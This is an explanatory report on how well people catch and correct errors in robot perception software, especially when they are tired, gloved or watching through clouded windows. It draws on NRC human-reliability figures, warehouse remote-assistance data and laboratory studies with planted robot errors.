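# How reliably people correct the errors of robot and AI perception when tired or wearing protective equipment

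## What it takes for a person to correct a machine's perception error

Many robots and some vehicles rely on learned perception software, usually a neural network trained on examples, to identify and locate objects. The software makes mistakes, and employers often expect a person nearby to catch them. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, examines how well people do this. The question is hardest to answer for physical work in which errors are rare, missing one has serious consequences, and the person may be tired or wearing protective equipment (gloves, masks, respirators, visors and suits).

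A robot arm might be sorting old waste in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material, when its perception software labels a broken blade among the rags as cloth. The arm carries the blade towards the bag for soft waste. A worker in thick gloves is watching through a clouded window, seven hours into a shift in which the robot had made no mistakes until now. Unless the worker intervenes, the blade will go into a bag that it can cut.

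The scene is invented, but Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin (2026) describe its elements in *Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction*: canisters whose exact contents nobody knows until they are opened, sharp objects among the waste, and small or clouded viewing windows. They list misclassifying waste among the errors to expect, and warn that small undetected errors can compound into severe ones.

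### What the software reports, and how it goes wrong

The usual tool for this kind of work is an object detector, which takes in an image and produces a list of detected objects. Each entry has a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a label such as "cloth" or "blade", and a confidence score, normally between 0 and 1.

*TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020), a toolbox for diagnosing object detectors, sorts errors by comparing each reported box with the true one. It measures the match by intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. By default, a box that scores at least 0.5 against a real object but carries the wrong label is a classification error, and a box with the right label that scores between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error. The other errors are boxes that are wrong in both respects, boxes that duplicate an object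 already detected, boxes on bare background, and objects the detector misses altogether.

The blade example is a classification error. Wrong labels, wrong locations and missed objects matter most to someone working beside a robot, though how much each matters depends on the job. Bolya and colleagues point out that in tumour detection the label arguably matters more than the position, since a person can adjust the position by hand, whereas a slight position error can spoil a robot's grasp.

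Nakaya, Higuchi and Ishida (2026), in *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors*, give reasons to be cautious about using confidence scores to flag errors. A network's stated probabilities may not match how often it is right, and the mismatch can vary with the size and position of the box, so a score alone does not show whether a prediction is right or wrong. The software might well score the blade as cloth at 0.95. Missed objects are a worse problem, because they have no box and therefore no score for an alarm to use.

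### The four steps of a correction

Correcting an error, as the term is used here, means that the worker notices something is wrong, works out what is right, and enters the fix in time for it to help.

These steps roughly follow the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2022 for estimating how often people fail at safety tasks. It separates detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution, and adds coordination where several teams share a job. Diagnosis, the second step here, combines understanding and decisionmaking. In the glovebox, detection means seeing that the thing in the gripper glints. Diagnosis means realising that it is a blade and belongs with the sharps. Execution means pressing the stop button and choosing the right category on a screen while wearing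 gloves.

The NRC method treats lack of time as a separate way to fail. If Pc is the chance of failing at any of the other steps when there is time enough, and Pt is the chance that the job needs more time than there is, the overall chance of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

If each is 1%, P is about 2%. The time available starts when the cue reaches the person, which may be well after the error occurs. A worker who first sees the blade when it is already over the bag has little time left to correct the error.

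Different conditions interfere with different steps. To account for this, the NRC method applies weights to a base probability of failure. A weight of 1 leaves the probability unchanged, and a weight of 2 doubles it. The table gives the weights for the conditions closest to those in the glovebox scene. A dash means the method assigns no weight.

| Condition | Detection | Understanding | Decision | Execution |
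|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy protective clothes or gloves | – | – | – | 1.5 |
| Very low visibility, such as heavy smoke | 5 | – | – | 5 |
| Poor lighting | 2 | – | – | 2 |
| Heat above 33°C, or high humidity | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.5 |
| Over 30 minutes of demanding, continuous attention | 2.5 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Over 4 hours of mentally demanding work | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Sleep deprivation | 2 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 2 |

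On this account, gloves make it harder to enter a correction but don't affect the other steps, which seems right. That pattern is less convincing for visors, which have no row of their own. A fogged or scratched visor impairs sight, so the rows on visibility and lighting are probably a better guide. Several of the other rows cover forms of fatigue, which differ in their effects. Lost sleep and prolonged attention mainly affect noticing the error and carrying out the correction, while heat mostly affects carrying it out.

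The NRC's method also accounts for rarity in its base probabilities of failure. For a situation that staff rarely meet, these are 1.2% for detection, 10% each for understanding and decisionmaking, and 3.3% for execution. Someone who has not had to overrule the robot for months may see the problem and still be unsure what to do about it. People also tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

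All these figures come from a method built for nuclear plant staff, and its data combine many kinds of task. They are a reasonable guide to which step a condition could impair, but they don't reliably predict how often a particular worker will miss a particular robot's mistakes.

### Flagged errors and silent errors

The worker has to notice an error unaided only when the machine does not flag it. In a flagged error, the machine detects a definite or possible mistake, stops, and prompts a person for input. If the arm had stopped over the rags, shown a picture of the blade and requested a label, the worker would have started at the second step, with the robot standing still. A silent error is one that the machine does not detect. The arm keeps moving, the screen shows nothing unusual, and the person must find the mistake unprompted.

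When a robot makes a silent error, it can log the episode as successful even though the outcome was wrong. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (Bedi, 2026) calls this a "false success". A stalled joint leaves an obvious trace in the robot's data, but an object two centimetres from where it should be may leave almost no trace. The blade in the soft-waste bag would also count as a false success, because the arm gripped something, moved it and released it in the place that matched its label.

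The NRC's base figures give some idea of how much a prompt helps detection. When nothing makes detection difficult, the method puts the chance of failing to detect at 0.01%, the lowest value it uses. The chance rises to 5% when no alarm directs the person, who must actively search, and to 10% when there is also no cue or rule and the person must rely on experience alone. These rates are 500 and 1,000 times the lowest value, before accounting for fatigue or a clouded window.

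Automation complacency and the vigilance decrement make silent errors even harder to catch. Automation complacency means checking a machine less because it has usually been right. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, links it to conditions in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. The vigilance decrement means that people detect less, or respond more slowly, the longer they keep watch. Both are more likely on a quiet shift when the robot is usually right and the operator has other work to do.

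A machine cannot flag every error it makes, because software that detects failures is itself fallible. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that its own detector can miss failures and can raise false alarms that interrupt the work unnecessarily. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that too many reports, or too many false ones, can lead people to ignore them.

Correcting a robot also takes a person's attention. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) calculate when a robot that has already detected a failure should consult someone instead of acting on its own diagnosis. They assign each action a penalty, measured in units of one retry. A correct repair counts as 1, a question as 3, and a wrong repair as 10 plus the correct repair that must follow it. They assume that the human answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If the robot's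 diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting alone and 6 − 1.5p for asking. Asking therefore has the lower penalty whenever p is below about 0.59. If a question counts as 6 instead of 3, the threshold drops to 0.24, and if it counts as 10, the robot should never ask.

The costs are assumed, but the calculation shows that designers partly determine what share of errors reaches a person. For the worker, a robot that detects a failure, misdiagnoses it and carries on has made a silent error.

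### How many errors are left

The pieces fit into one formula for the residual error rate, the share of cases still wrong after the person has had the chance to correct them:

R = e[f(1 − c) + (1 − f)(1 − d·c)] + (1 − e)w

- e is the machine's error rate.
- f is the share of its errors that it flags.
- c is the chance that a person fixes an error once aware of it, which takes in diagnosis, entry and timing.
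- d is the chance that a person notices a silent error.
- w is the rate of wrong corrections, in which a person changes a correct output into an incorrect one.

The first term in the square brackets covers flagged errors that the person fails to fix. The second covers silent errors, which the person must both notice and fix. The last part of the formula covers correct cases that the person makes wrong.

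As an example with invented numbers, suppose a robot makes 10,000 picks with e = 1%, f = 80%, c = 98%, d = 50% and w = 0. It makes 100 errors and flags 80 of them, and the person fails to fix 1.6 of those. The person notices and fixes 49% of the 20 silent errors, which leaves 10.2. About 12 errors remain, and about 10 of them were silent, although only a fifth of the original errors were silent.

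With these numbers, getting better at the fix itself achieves little. Raising c to 100% would still leave 10 errors, while raising d to 90%, in line with the NRC's 10% failure rate for uncued detection, would leave about 4. The number of errors left therefore depends heavily on d, which rarity, complacency and long hours of watching all lower.

Wrong corrections are easy to overlook because w looks so small. If w is 0.1% in the same example, the person spoils about 10 of the 9,900 correct picks, which raises total errors from about 12 to about 22. False flags can produce such a rate. If the robot wrongly queries 2% of its correct picks, the person receives 198 needless requests alongside the 80 genuine ones, and answering one in twenty of the needless requests wrongly spoils about 10 picks.

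A better robot makes this problem worse in relative terms. If the machine's error rate falls to 0.1% and everything else stays the same, including w at 0.1%, the robot makes 10 errors in 10,000 picks. The person fixes nearly 9 of them and introduces about 10 new ones, so the result is slightly worse than if nobody had checked. The formula doesn't measure whether the result is also more dangerous, because it counts a rag in the sharps bin, which wastes space, the same as a blade in the soft waste, which can cut someone.

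The formula also makes simplifications that probably overstate the person's reliability. It uses the same c for both kinds of error, yet a flagged error usually comes with a stationary robot, and a silent one with a moving arm and less and less time to act. It uses a single value of d for a whole shift. It also multiplies probabilities as if cases that are hard for the machine were no harder than average for the person, but the same clouded window may obscure the view for both, making their failures dependent. Accounting for any of these would tend to raise the estimated number of silent errors that survive.

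## Warehouse picking robots that call a person for help

Some warehouses run robot arms that stop when a pick goes wrong and send a picture to a person, who shows them which item to take. The robots flag most of the errors, so the person seldom has to notice a problem unaided. The operators sit at a desk and use a mouse with bare hands, so the evidence doesn't cover gloves, masks or heat. None of the studies tested tired operators.

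Much of the evidence comes from one company, Plus One Robotics of Texas, which sells vision software for picking robots and employs people to help the robots remotely. Its systems had made more than two billion picks by April 2026, according to the company announcement *Plus One Robotics Surpasses 2 Billion Picks and Celebrates 10 Years* (RoboticsTomorrow, 2026).

### A remote correction, step by step

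The robot arm works over a conveyor, a pallet or a tote (an open plastic box). A neural network outlines the items in a camera image, and the software chooses one and sends the arm's suction cups to it. New packaging or a confusing pile can make this process fail. *Robots Work, People Rule*, by Suay, Majumdar and Grollman, who all worked for Plus One, describes what happens next.

1. The robot detects that a pick has failed, or its software cannot find a good one. It stops and sends the camera image to a queue.
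2. A remote operator, whom the company calls a crew chief, hears a beep and sees the image on a screen.
3. The crew chief clicks the item to pick next. If nothing is left to pick, the crew chief chooses "Empty", and a menu covers other problems.
4. The arm goes to the chosen item and then returns to working alone.
5. The system stores the image and the answer, and engineers later use them to retrain the neural network.

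This job is easy when judged by the four steps of a correction, and it has several advantages that the worker at the glovebox lacks. The robot detects the problem, and the person diagnoses it by choosing one item in a picture and corrects it with a click. Because the robot waits for the answer, a slow response reduces output somewhat but still fixes the problem.

In *A Day in the Life of a Crew Chief*, a promotional piece from Plus One Robotics, the narrator looks after 20 or more robots at once, with requests for help on one monitor and live video of a robot arm on another.

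Suay and colleagues put the whole exchange at five to six seconds. The later *From Human-in-the-Loop to AI-in-the-Loop*, from Plus One Robotics, gives about ten seconds, four to send the picture and six for the person to choose an item and draw a four-cornered outline around it. Both times are short compared with the minutes it takes someone to walk across a warehouse to a stopped robot.

### The 15-week deployment study

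Suay and colleagues followed one working installation for 15 weeks. Its detector had been trained on about 9,000 images. The robot called for help in about 23,000 of its roughly 36,000 pick cycles, or nearly two in three. The researchers took this as a sign that the goods in the warehouse looked quite unlike the training images.

Plus One Robotics acknowledges that new installations rely heavily on people. Its *Robots work. People rule* compares the crew chief to "training wheels" that keep performance up while the AI learns. The study therefore describes a system in its first months, when errors were common.

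The team then retrained the detector on data from the crew chiefs' answers and compared its average precision before and after. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 for how well a detector finds the objects in a set of images without reporting things that aren't there. To calculate it, researchers rank the detector's boxes from most to least confident and go down the list, counting a box as right if it overlaps a real object closely enough. At each point, precision is the share of boxes so far that are right, and recall is the share of real objects found so far. The score averages precision across all levels of recall.

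A wrong box lowers the average precision more when the detector is more confident in it. Suppose there are four parcels and the detector reports four boxes, ranked by confidence, of which the third is wrong. The precision at the three correct boxes is 1, 1 and 0.75, and the missed parcel counts as 0, so the average is 0.69. If the wrong box had ranked first, the precision at the correct boxes would have been 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75, and the average would have been 0.48.

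The first detector scored 0.95 on its original test images but only 0.58 on images from the warehouse. After retraining, it scored 0.82 on the warehouse images, and its score on the original images fell by less than 0.01.

This is a real improvement, but a score of 0.82 doesn't mean that 82% of picks succeed, because a pick can fail with a perfect outline or succeed with a poor one. The study doesn't report whether the robot called for help less often after retraining, which would matter most to a warehouse manager. It also doesn't specify whether the warehouse images in the final test were separate from those used for retraining. If they overlapped, 0.82 is too high.

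### The company's later figures

Plus One Robotics claims in *Our Bet on Human-in-the-Loop Automation* that its remote staff can correct more than 98% of the issues they meet. It says they respond in two to five seconds and the robot is stopped for five to ten. For a sample of 60 robots at five customers, the company reports 3.8 million remote interventions in 250 million picks, or about 1.5%. These are the company's own figures, from an article arguing for its product.

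The 98% appears to be the share of problems solved without anyone walking to the robot, so it doesn't measure how many answers were right. A crew chief could click a poor item, watch the pick fail, then click another and succeed, and the problem would still count as solved remotely.

The article's savings figures are hard to reconcile. It puts the cost of 300,000 local interventions at $15 million ($50 each) and the same number of remote ones at $750,000 ($2.50 each). At those rates, 3.8 million remote fixes would have saved about $180 million, but the company puts the actual saving for these customers at nearly $5 million in 2023. The article doesn't explain the gap, though perhaps most of the calls would never have needed a visit.

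Some of the fall from 64% of picks to 1.5% is probably progress. But the two figures come from different sets of robots handling different goods, so they don't measure how much retraining contributed.

### Calling for help before the pick

A warehouse robot can wait until a pick fails before calling a person for help if the failure is only a dropped parcel. In a factory, a robot arm that grips the wrong part may jam a machine, so it helps if the robot calls before a pick fails.

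Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Maryland built such a system for bins of mixed parts. *Enhancing Robotic Unstructured Bin-Picking Performance by Enabling Remote Human Interventions* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nagendra and colleagues, 2016) describes software that identifies a part and its pose (position and orientation), then estimates how good the match is. If the software's confidence is high enough, the robot goes ahead. If not, it calls a remote person to resolve the doubt before the arm moves.

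The team tested this on Baxter, a two-armed research robot. A companion article, *Addressing Perception Uncertainty Induced Failure Modes in Robotic Bin-Picking* (Kaipa, Kankanhalli-Nag and colleagues, 2016), describes another case in which the robot may call a person, when it recognises a part but is too unsure of its pose to plan how to separate it from the pile. If a part sits slightly askew in the gripper, the robot corrects its final placement without a person's help, using a set of small positioning moves that need no extra sensing.

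So the NIST design gives each kind of uncertainty to whoever can best resolve it. People are good at recognising a half-buried part in a picture, but they would have more trouble judging a small misalignment from a distance, which the robot can deal with mechanically.

Whether the robot calls for help depends on its confidence estimate, so Nakaya and colleagues' caution about such scores applies. If the software identifies a bracket as a hinge with high confidence, the robot proceeds without asking anyone to check. Designers have to weigh missed errors against unnecessary calls when they set the threshold.

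### Three gains that a single click can bring

When a crew chief answers a robot's call for help, the robot may pick the right item, the line may start moving again, and the company may gain an example for training. Accounts of this work often treat these benefits as one, but they need to be measured separately because one can occur without the others.

**Fixing the pick** is correction in the strict sense. The closest thing to a controlled test of it is *Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Robotic Grasping* (Leeper, Hsiao and colleagues, 2012). In that study, 48 adults, few of whom knew much about robots, used a remote-controlled two-armed robot called the PR2 to pick up household objects. Each person used one of four methods in three ten-minute rounds: a cluttered table, the same table with fragile-looking vases, and a crowded shelf.

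| Method | What the person did | What the robot did | Average objects grasped per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Dragged the gripper all the way to the object | Followed the person's movements | 3.7 |
| Waypoints | Set and approved one position at a time | Moved in a straight line to each | 3.1 |
| Grasp execution | Set only the final position of the gripper | Planned a path around obstacles | 6.2 |
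| Grasp planning | Clicked near an object, then accepted or adjusted a suggested grasp | Suggested grasps and planned the path | 6.1 |

People using the last two methods grasped more objects and had fewer major collisions than people using direct control, even though the path planner itself caused seven major collisions. Participants rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire, and the ratings did not differ significantly between methods.

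The trial measured how much work a novice and a robot got done together, not how often people caught a robot's mistakes. On average, suggesting grasps to people brought no improvement over letting them choose their own. A suggestion turned green once the software found that the arm could reach it without a collision. The software didn't check whether the object would sit firmly in the gripper, and capable operators often accepted green suggestions without checking this themselves. Others adjusted a good suggestion until it became a bad one.

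Operators using the same interface sometimes failed to notice that a grasp was bad and accepted it, and sometimes spoiled a good grasp by correcting it. Telling them to trust the interface less would probably have led them to accept fewer bad grasps but spoil more good ones. Leeper and colleagues conclude that operators need to know which checks are their own responsibility.

A person can keep the line moving without making a correct pick. For example, a crew chief who reports an empty tote gets the robot working again without picking anything. The company also says that torn suction cups can make a robot fail repeatedly. A person who recognises the pattern can call for a spare part and, in the meantime, choose items that the damaged gripper can still lift. The 98% figure and the five-to-ten-second stops also relate to keeping the line moving, because they measure how long the robot stands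 idle and how often somebody has to walk to it.

**Improving the model** brings a later benefit, measured by how well the robot does without help. Examples are the rise in average precision from 0.58 to 0.82 and a result from Lausanne that is easy to mistake for a measure of human correction.

In *Online Imitation Learning for Manipulation via Decaying Relative Correction through Teleoperation*, Pan, Cheng and Hughes (2025) trained a small robot arm to harvest artificial raspberries and to wipe stains off a whiteboard. The raspberries were 16 mm across and hung from hooks on a rope. The arm first learned each task from 20 demonstrations. An expert then watched it work and pressed a foot pedal to take over whenever it was going wrong.

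Taking over meant nudging the arm with a handle, and the nudge faded gradually instead of stopping dead. If the expert shifts the gripper by an offset v, then t steps later the robot still adds

v(1 − r)^t

to its own planned movement, where r is the rate of decay. With r at 10%, about a third of the shift remains after ten steps. The expert therefore didn't have to hold the arm on course continuously, and had to intervene in about 30% fewer steps than when overriding it completely.

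The team retrained the robot after every ten corrected runs. They report that after three rounds, success across the two tasks had risen from 30% to above 80%. In the detailed results, success on raspberries alone rose from 15% to nearly 90%. These figures measure how well the retrained robot worked on its own. They don't measure what share of its mistakes the expert caught, or how often a correction rescued the attempt in progress.

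The scoring was also generous. Picking a raspberry but failing to deliver it to the box earned half a point, so a score of 15% over 20 trials could mean three raspberries delivered or six picked but not delivered. When the team retrained the robot on green tomatoes, ten corrected runs raised its success on them from under 10% to over 80%, but its performance on raspberries dropped slightly. The Plus One detector also got slightly worse on its original images. A stored correction improves the robot on similar cases, but somebody has to keep checking its performance on others.

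### What the figures leave out

These studies include little data on **silent errors**, which the robot doesn't detect. In the Plus One study, a call begins when the robot detects a failure, so all 23,000 calls were about errors it had flagged. About 13,000 other cycles passed without a call. If the arm had lifted two parcels together in 1% of those, about 130 errors would have occurred without a request to a crew chief, but the study doesn't give the actual number. The Lausanne experiment is unusual among those described here because the expert had to spot errors unprompted, but it counted only the corrections the expert made.

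Crew chiefs catch some problems that the robot misses. The company describes them as its best defence against spilled packages, torn belts and other rare faults, but does not report how many they notice or miss. With 20 robots to cover and requests arriving on another screen, nobody could watch every arm all the time.

Data on wrong corrections are almost as hard to find. Plus One Robotics reports that crew chiefs "top 95%" in first-pass success, meaning that more than 95% of the items they choose are picked successfully at the first attempt. At that rate, up to 190,000 of the 3.8 million interventions in the company's sample would have been unsuccessful. Most of these probably did little harm, since a robot that fails to lift a parcel detects the failure and can request help again.

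Mistakes in this work also do little harm. When a robot unloads a pallet, every parcel has to come off eventually, and the company notes that there is often no single right choice for which goes next. A crew chief who clicks the second-best parcel loses a few seconds at most. Sorting nuclear waste is quite different, because a person can give a wrong answer and the robot would carry it out exactly. The 95% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to that kind of task.

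Even in a warehouse, a wrong answer can affect later picks. The company says that it trains new models directly on crew chiefs' answers, without further human labelling. This saves a great deal of work, but the models could learn mistakes that crew chiefs make habitually. Tests that use the same answers as the standard would then count those mistakes as correct.

No account reports operator hours, but they can be roughly estimated. At six seconds each, 3.8 million answers take about 6,300 hours, not counting breaks or waiting time. If the sample covers only 2023, as the savings figure suggests, each robot called for help about seven times an hour on average. A person looking after 20 robots would then receive a call about every 25 seconds.

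Crew chiefs answer frequent calls, unlike people who watch over a robot that hardly ever fails, so they get steady practice and have little time to drift off. The calls may also tire them. Robotics 24/7's *How Supervised Autonomy Keeps Robot Arms Moving* reports that crew chiefs are available around the clock, so some of them must work at night. The company has published response times and success rates, but not how either changes between the first and eighth hours of a shift, or between day and night. Its system stores every request and answer, so these comparisons should be fairly easy to make.

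The six-second average comes from people who worked at a desk without gloves or masks. They used a mouse to click one item among several, which is a small, precise movement, so the average can't be used to predict how long the task would take in thick rubber gloves at a touchscreen.

### Robots that recover on their own

Since 2025 robots have taken over more of the recovery. This changes which errors reach a person.

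Amazon's Vulcan Pick system takes ordered items out of fabric shelves, where each compartment typically holds between two and eight products. Its developers, Park, Kulick and colleagues, report in *Vulcan Pick* on 6,561 requests from the first three months of 2025, of which the robot attempted 5,157. It measured the pressure in its suction cup to tell whether it was holding something, and a camera on its arm tracked the items as they shifted. If the grip was poor or the item came loose, the robot worked out a new grasp and tried again, up to three times. If a neighbouring item was about to fall out, it pushed the items back.

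These adjustments raised the success rate from 86% to 91%. With them, the robot completed about a third of the attempts that would otherwise have failed (243 of 710) without human help.

For 19% of all requests, the robot opened the compartment but found no safe way to pick the item, so the warehouse sent the request to a station where people pick by hand. Software that examines photographs of the shelves in advance had already screened out many difficult items, and without it the share was over 60%. When the robot asks for help at this site, a person does the whole pick using their own perception instead of correcting the robot's.

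About 65% of the failures that remained after the retries were missed picks, which a pressure gauge detects well. In another 26% the robot pulled out more than one item, and in 3% it took the wrong one. Together these two errors made up 137 of the 5,157 attempts, or 2.7%. The developers counted them by reviewing the attempts by hand. One cause was near-identical packaging, such as black earbuds beside white ones. The suction pressure is the same for either colour, so a robot needs some other check to detect that it has the wrong box.

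Two other papers take a similar approach. In *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success*, Wang, van Baar and colleagues (2025) at Amazon trained a model to predict whether a pick will succeed before the arm attempts it, so that the robot can choose a better one. The training data came from live operations and had about 11 successes for every failure. *Vision-Based Early Fault Diagnosis and Self-Recovery for Strawberry Harvesting Robots* (2026) describes a robot that uses a tiny camera in the base of its gripper to predict when a strawberry is slipping. The robot went on to harvest 81.25% of the slipping fruit.

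Touch also helps. In *CoTacWAM*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a robot pressure-sensitive fingertips and a separate detector for failed attempts. When a plug jammed against a socket, the robot pulled it back and tried again. Over 20 trials of each task, retries raised the robot's success rate from 50% to 80% at inserting plugs and from 80% to 100% at wiping a whiteboard.

A robot can only retry a failure that it detects, so several groups have tried to improve detection with vision-language models, which take in images and answer questions about them in words. In *Fail-RAG*, Salvi and Hu (2026) have such a model compare the current scene with a library of pictures of past failures. This raised detection accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points over standard models across five kinds of robot operation. In *Self-Refining Vision Language Model for Robotic Failure Detection and Reasoning*,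 Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), some of them from Amazon, have a model revise its answer over several rounds. They report detection rates up to 30% better than earlier methods.

Better detection lets a robot flag errors it would otherwise have missed, and successful retries correct errors before a person has to look at them. People still contribute, but they do more of their work before the robot runs unattended. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot at a Siemens factory in Germany that tucks transparent bags into cardboard packages. The team recorded 2,535 episodes, about ten hours in total, and included examples of how to recover from recurring failures.

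### The errors left for the person

The remaining cases are harder than those people handled before. Some are picks that the robot has abandoned after several attempts. Crew chiefs' 95% first-pass success rate comes from a mix that included many easy calls, and it could well fall as robots learn to handle those themselves.

A person can see some errors that a model can't. *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared comments from a human expert with comments from a vision-language model. The system they tested writes a program for a robot arm, runs it, and rewrites it in response to a comment such as "grasp the cup from the top". For each of eight tasks, the system received up to five comments from one of the two sources, and the team then tested the final program ten times. Averaged over the tasks, the robot succeeded in about 81% of runs after human comments and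 38% after the model's.

The model's comments worked as well as the expert's on two simple tasks, putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket. On three others, including finding a banana under a cloth, the robot succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with the expert's comments and never with the model's. Newer models may well narrow the gap.

One failure shows why the model had trouble. The robot's depth sensor misjudged a distance, so the gripper let go of an object too far above the surface. A person could see the gap immediately, but it was hard to make out from the camera images alone. An automatic checker that depends on the robot's own sensors is likely to miss their errors.

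An image that misleads a robot may also mislead a remote operator. Plus One's crew chiefs answer requests by looking at the image that the robot used. This works well when the image is good and the software has misread it. When glare, a transparent bag or a bad angle makes the image itself misleading, the crew chief starts from the same poor evidence. Somebody standing beside the robot can lean over and look, although in a hazardous place that person may have to look through a visor.

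Plus One Robotics tested whether AI could do the crew chief's job, leaving out rare faults such as a torn belt or a burst package. For each of 6,000 past calls for help, one model outlined the items in the picture and another, Google's Gemini, chose which to pick next. Gemini's choice matched the crew chief's less than 30% of the time. Several choices may be acceptable, so the company also asked expert crew chiefs to judge the AI's selections, and they approved 80%. The company compares this with the 95% for people, although the 80% comes from experts judging pictures and the 95% from actual picks.

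It decided that the AI wasn't ready to answer calls alone, and is exploring a compromise in which the AI marks an item and the crew chief approves or changes the choice. This would save effort on most calls. But the crew chief, who now looks at the pile and chooses an item, would instead be checking suggestions that are usually right. Leeper and colleagues' operators were in the same position, and they accepted bad grasps and spoiled good ones. To measure how often people catch bad suggestions, researchers have to know which ones are bad, and the simplest way to know is to plant the errors.

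## Laboratory tests with robot arms that make planted errors

Researchers who plant errors in a robot's work know the total, so they can calculate what share people correct. Several groups have run such experiments with robot arms since 2020. Their volunteers were mostly young adults who worked with bare hands in short sessions, and the researchers did not deliberately tire them first. The results therefore indicate how well people correct robots in favourable conditions.

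### Steering the arm or supervising it

*The Impacts of Unreliable Autonomy in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Lin, Unni Krishnan and Li, 2023) tested 13 people at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts. Each person used a hand-held controller to operate a remote robot arm, which they watched on a monitor. They had to put three coloured objects into boxes of matching colours in a fixed order. A full run took six actions, a grasp and a placement for each object.

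The team compared three ways of dividing the work:

- **Manual control:** the person steers the arm throughout.
- **Shared control:** the person steers the arm close to an object or box, then presses a button, and the robot makes the precise grasp or placement.
- **Supervisory control:** the robot carries out the whole sequence, while the person approves its actions or takes over to correct them.

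The participants began with a robot that made no errors. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Manual | Shared | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Workload score from a questionnaire | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Usability score out of 100 | 57 | 77 | 93 |
| Visual engagement | 71% | 63% | 48% |

An eye tracker measured visual engagement, the share of the run that a person spent looking at the objects, the boxes or the second camera view. Supervisory control was the easiest mode by every measure, and 12 of the 13 participants preferred it, but visual engagement was lowest in that mode.

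Both results have the same cause. Under manual and shared control, the arm moved only when someone steered it, and they had to look to steer. Shared control also used the person's gaze to work out which object they wanted. Under supervisory control, the robot steered itself, so people needed to look only when they had an action to approve. There were no errors to catch, so looking away did no harm. Supervisory runs were also much shorter, so people watched for only about 21 seconds per run, compared with 52 under shared control and 82 under manual control.

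Next, the same people used the shared and supervisory modes with one, two or three errors planted among the six actions. In a sequence error, the robot went for the wrong object or the wrong box. In a grasp or place error, it chose correctly but missed the object or put it down off target. The robot did not flag either kind of error. Participants could correct an error only before they confirmed the grasp or placement.

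The team scripted these mistakes and had given the robot the position of every object and box in advance, so the errors were not real failures of perception. To the person watching, though, a robot reaching for the wrong object looks much the same whether the error is scripted or caused by a misclassification.

Participants completed 73 of 78 runs successfully under shared control (94%) and 71 of 78 under supervisory control (91%), a difference too small to show that either mode is safer. Some participants said they felt more engaged under shared control and better able to respond to errors.

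The results don't include the share of errors that people caught, but the study's design allows a rough estimate. Each person faced 12 planned errors in each mode, or 156 per mode for the group. A run failed if even one mistake remained, whether the robot or the person had made it. People missed about 4% of the planned errors if each of the seven failed supervisory runs contained one missed error, and 13% if each contained three. Under these assumptions, d × c in the formula for the residual error rate, the chance that a person both notices and fixes a silent error, is 87% or more. The true figure could be lower because some planned errors may never have occurred, since a few participants did most of the work by hand when errors were frequent.

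The approval step probably helped because people knew when to look. In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) ran a test with no approval step. Their 33 participants watched a robot move an object onto a plate and were asked to say "stop" if it made a mistake. On average, they stopped it about 5 seconds after the start of its routine when it went for the wrong object, and after about 15 seconds when it chose the wrong plate, which happened later in the sequence.

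The robot in that study had a screen for a face, with cartoon eyes. When the eyes showed a small image of whatever the robot was attending to, people stopped it just under a second earlier on average than people who saw only ordinary eyes. A few stopped it about 10 seconds earlier. Most seemed to notice that it was looking at the wrong plate but waited until the arm moved before speaking. Early warning signs therefore save time only if people trust them enough to act.

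### Errors that are hard or easy to undo

In the Worcester experiment, wrong-object errors took more work to correct than missed grasps, because the person had to steer the arm to a different object or box instead of just nudging the gripper. Sequence errors led to longer arm movements and more physical effort in most conditions. Twelve of the 13 participants were more willing to keep using the robot's help if its errors were missed grasps.

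Runs also took longer with more errors, especially with three. Mental workload, which Lin and colleagues estimated from pupil size and eye movements, did not change significantly with the number of errors. Twelve people preferred supervisory control if errors were occasional, while five still preferred it if errors were frequent and five preferred manual control. One participant liked the higher level of autonomy, even with an unreliable robot, because it left them free for other duties. Competing duties also make automation complacency more likely, though the preference is reasonable in an office.

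Three years earlier, the same laboratory had tested an interface that flagged errors. In *Design of a High-level Teleoperation Interface*, White, Bisland and colleagues asked 25 people to stack three cups into a pyramid using Baxter, the research robot from the NIST bin-picking tests. Participants either moved the arm directly with a gamepad or selected a cup and a destination on a screen and let the robot move the cup. When the robot worked reliably, the screen was faster and scored better on every part of a workload questionnaire.

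The team then gave each pickup a 15%, 30% or 45% chance of a positioning error. A camera tracked a printed marker on the cup, and if the cup failed to rise with the gripper, a window let the person try again, continue or cancel. In a pilot test, this method detected more than 95% of failed grasps, but up to 30% of its alerts could be false because something had hidden the marker. The person therefore had to check the camera view before choosing.

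Runs took longer as the robot became less reliable, but ratings of mental demand, effort and performance did not change significantly. Only frustration ratings changed significantly, between the 15% and 45% conditions. With error rates below 30%, 19 of the 25 participants preferred the screen interface to the gamepad, and only one person's preference changed at 45%.

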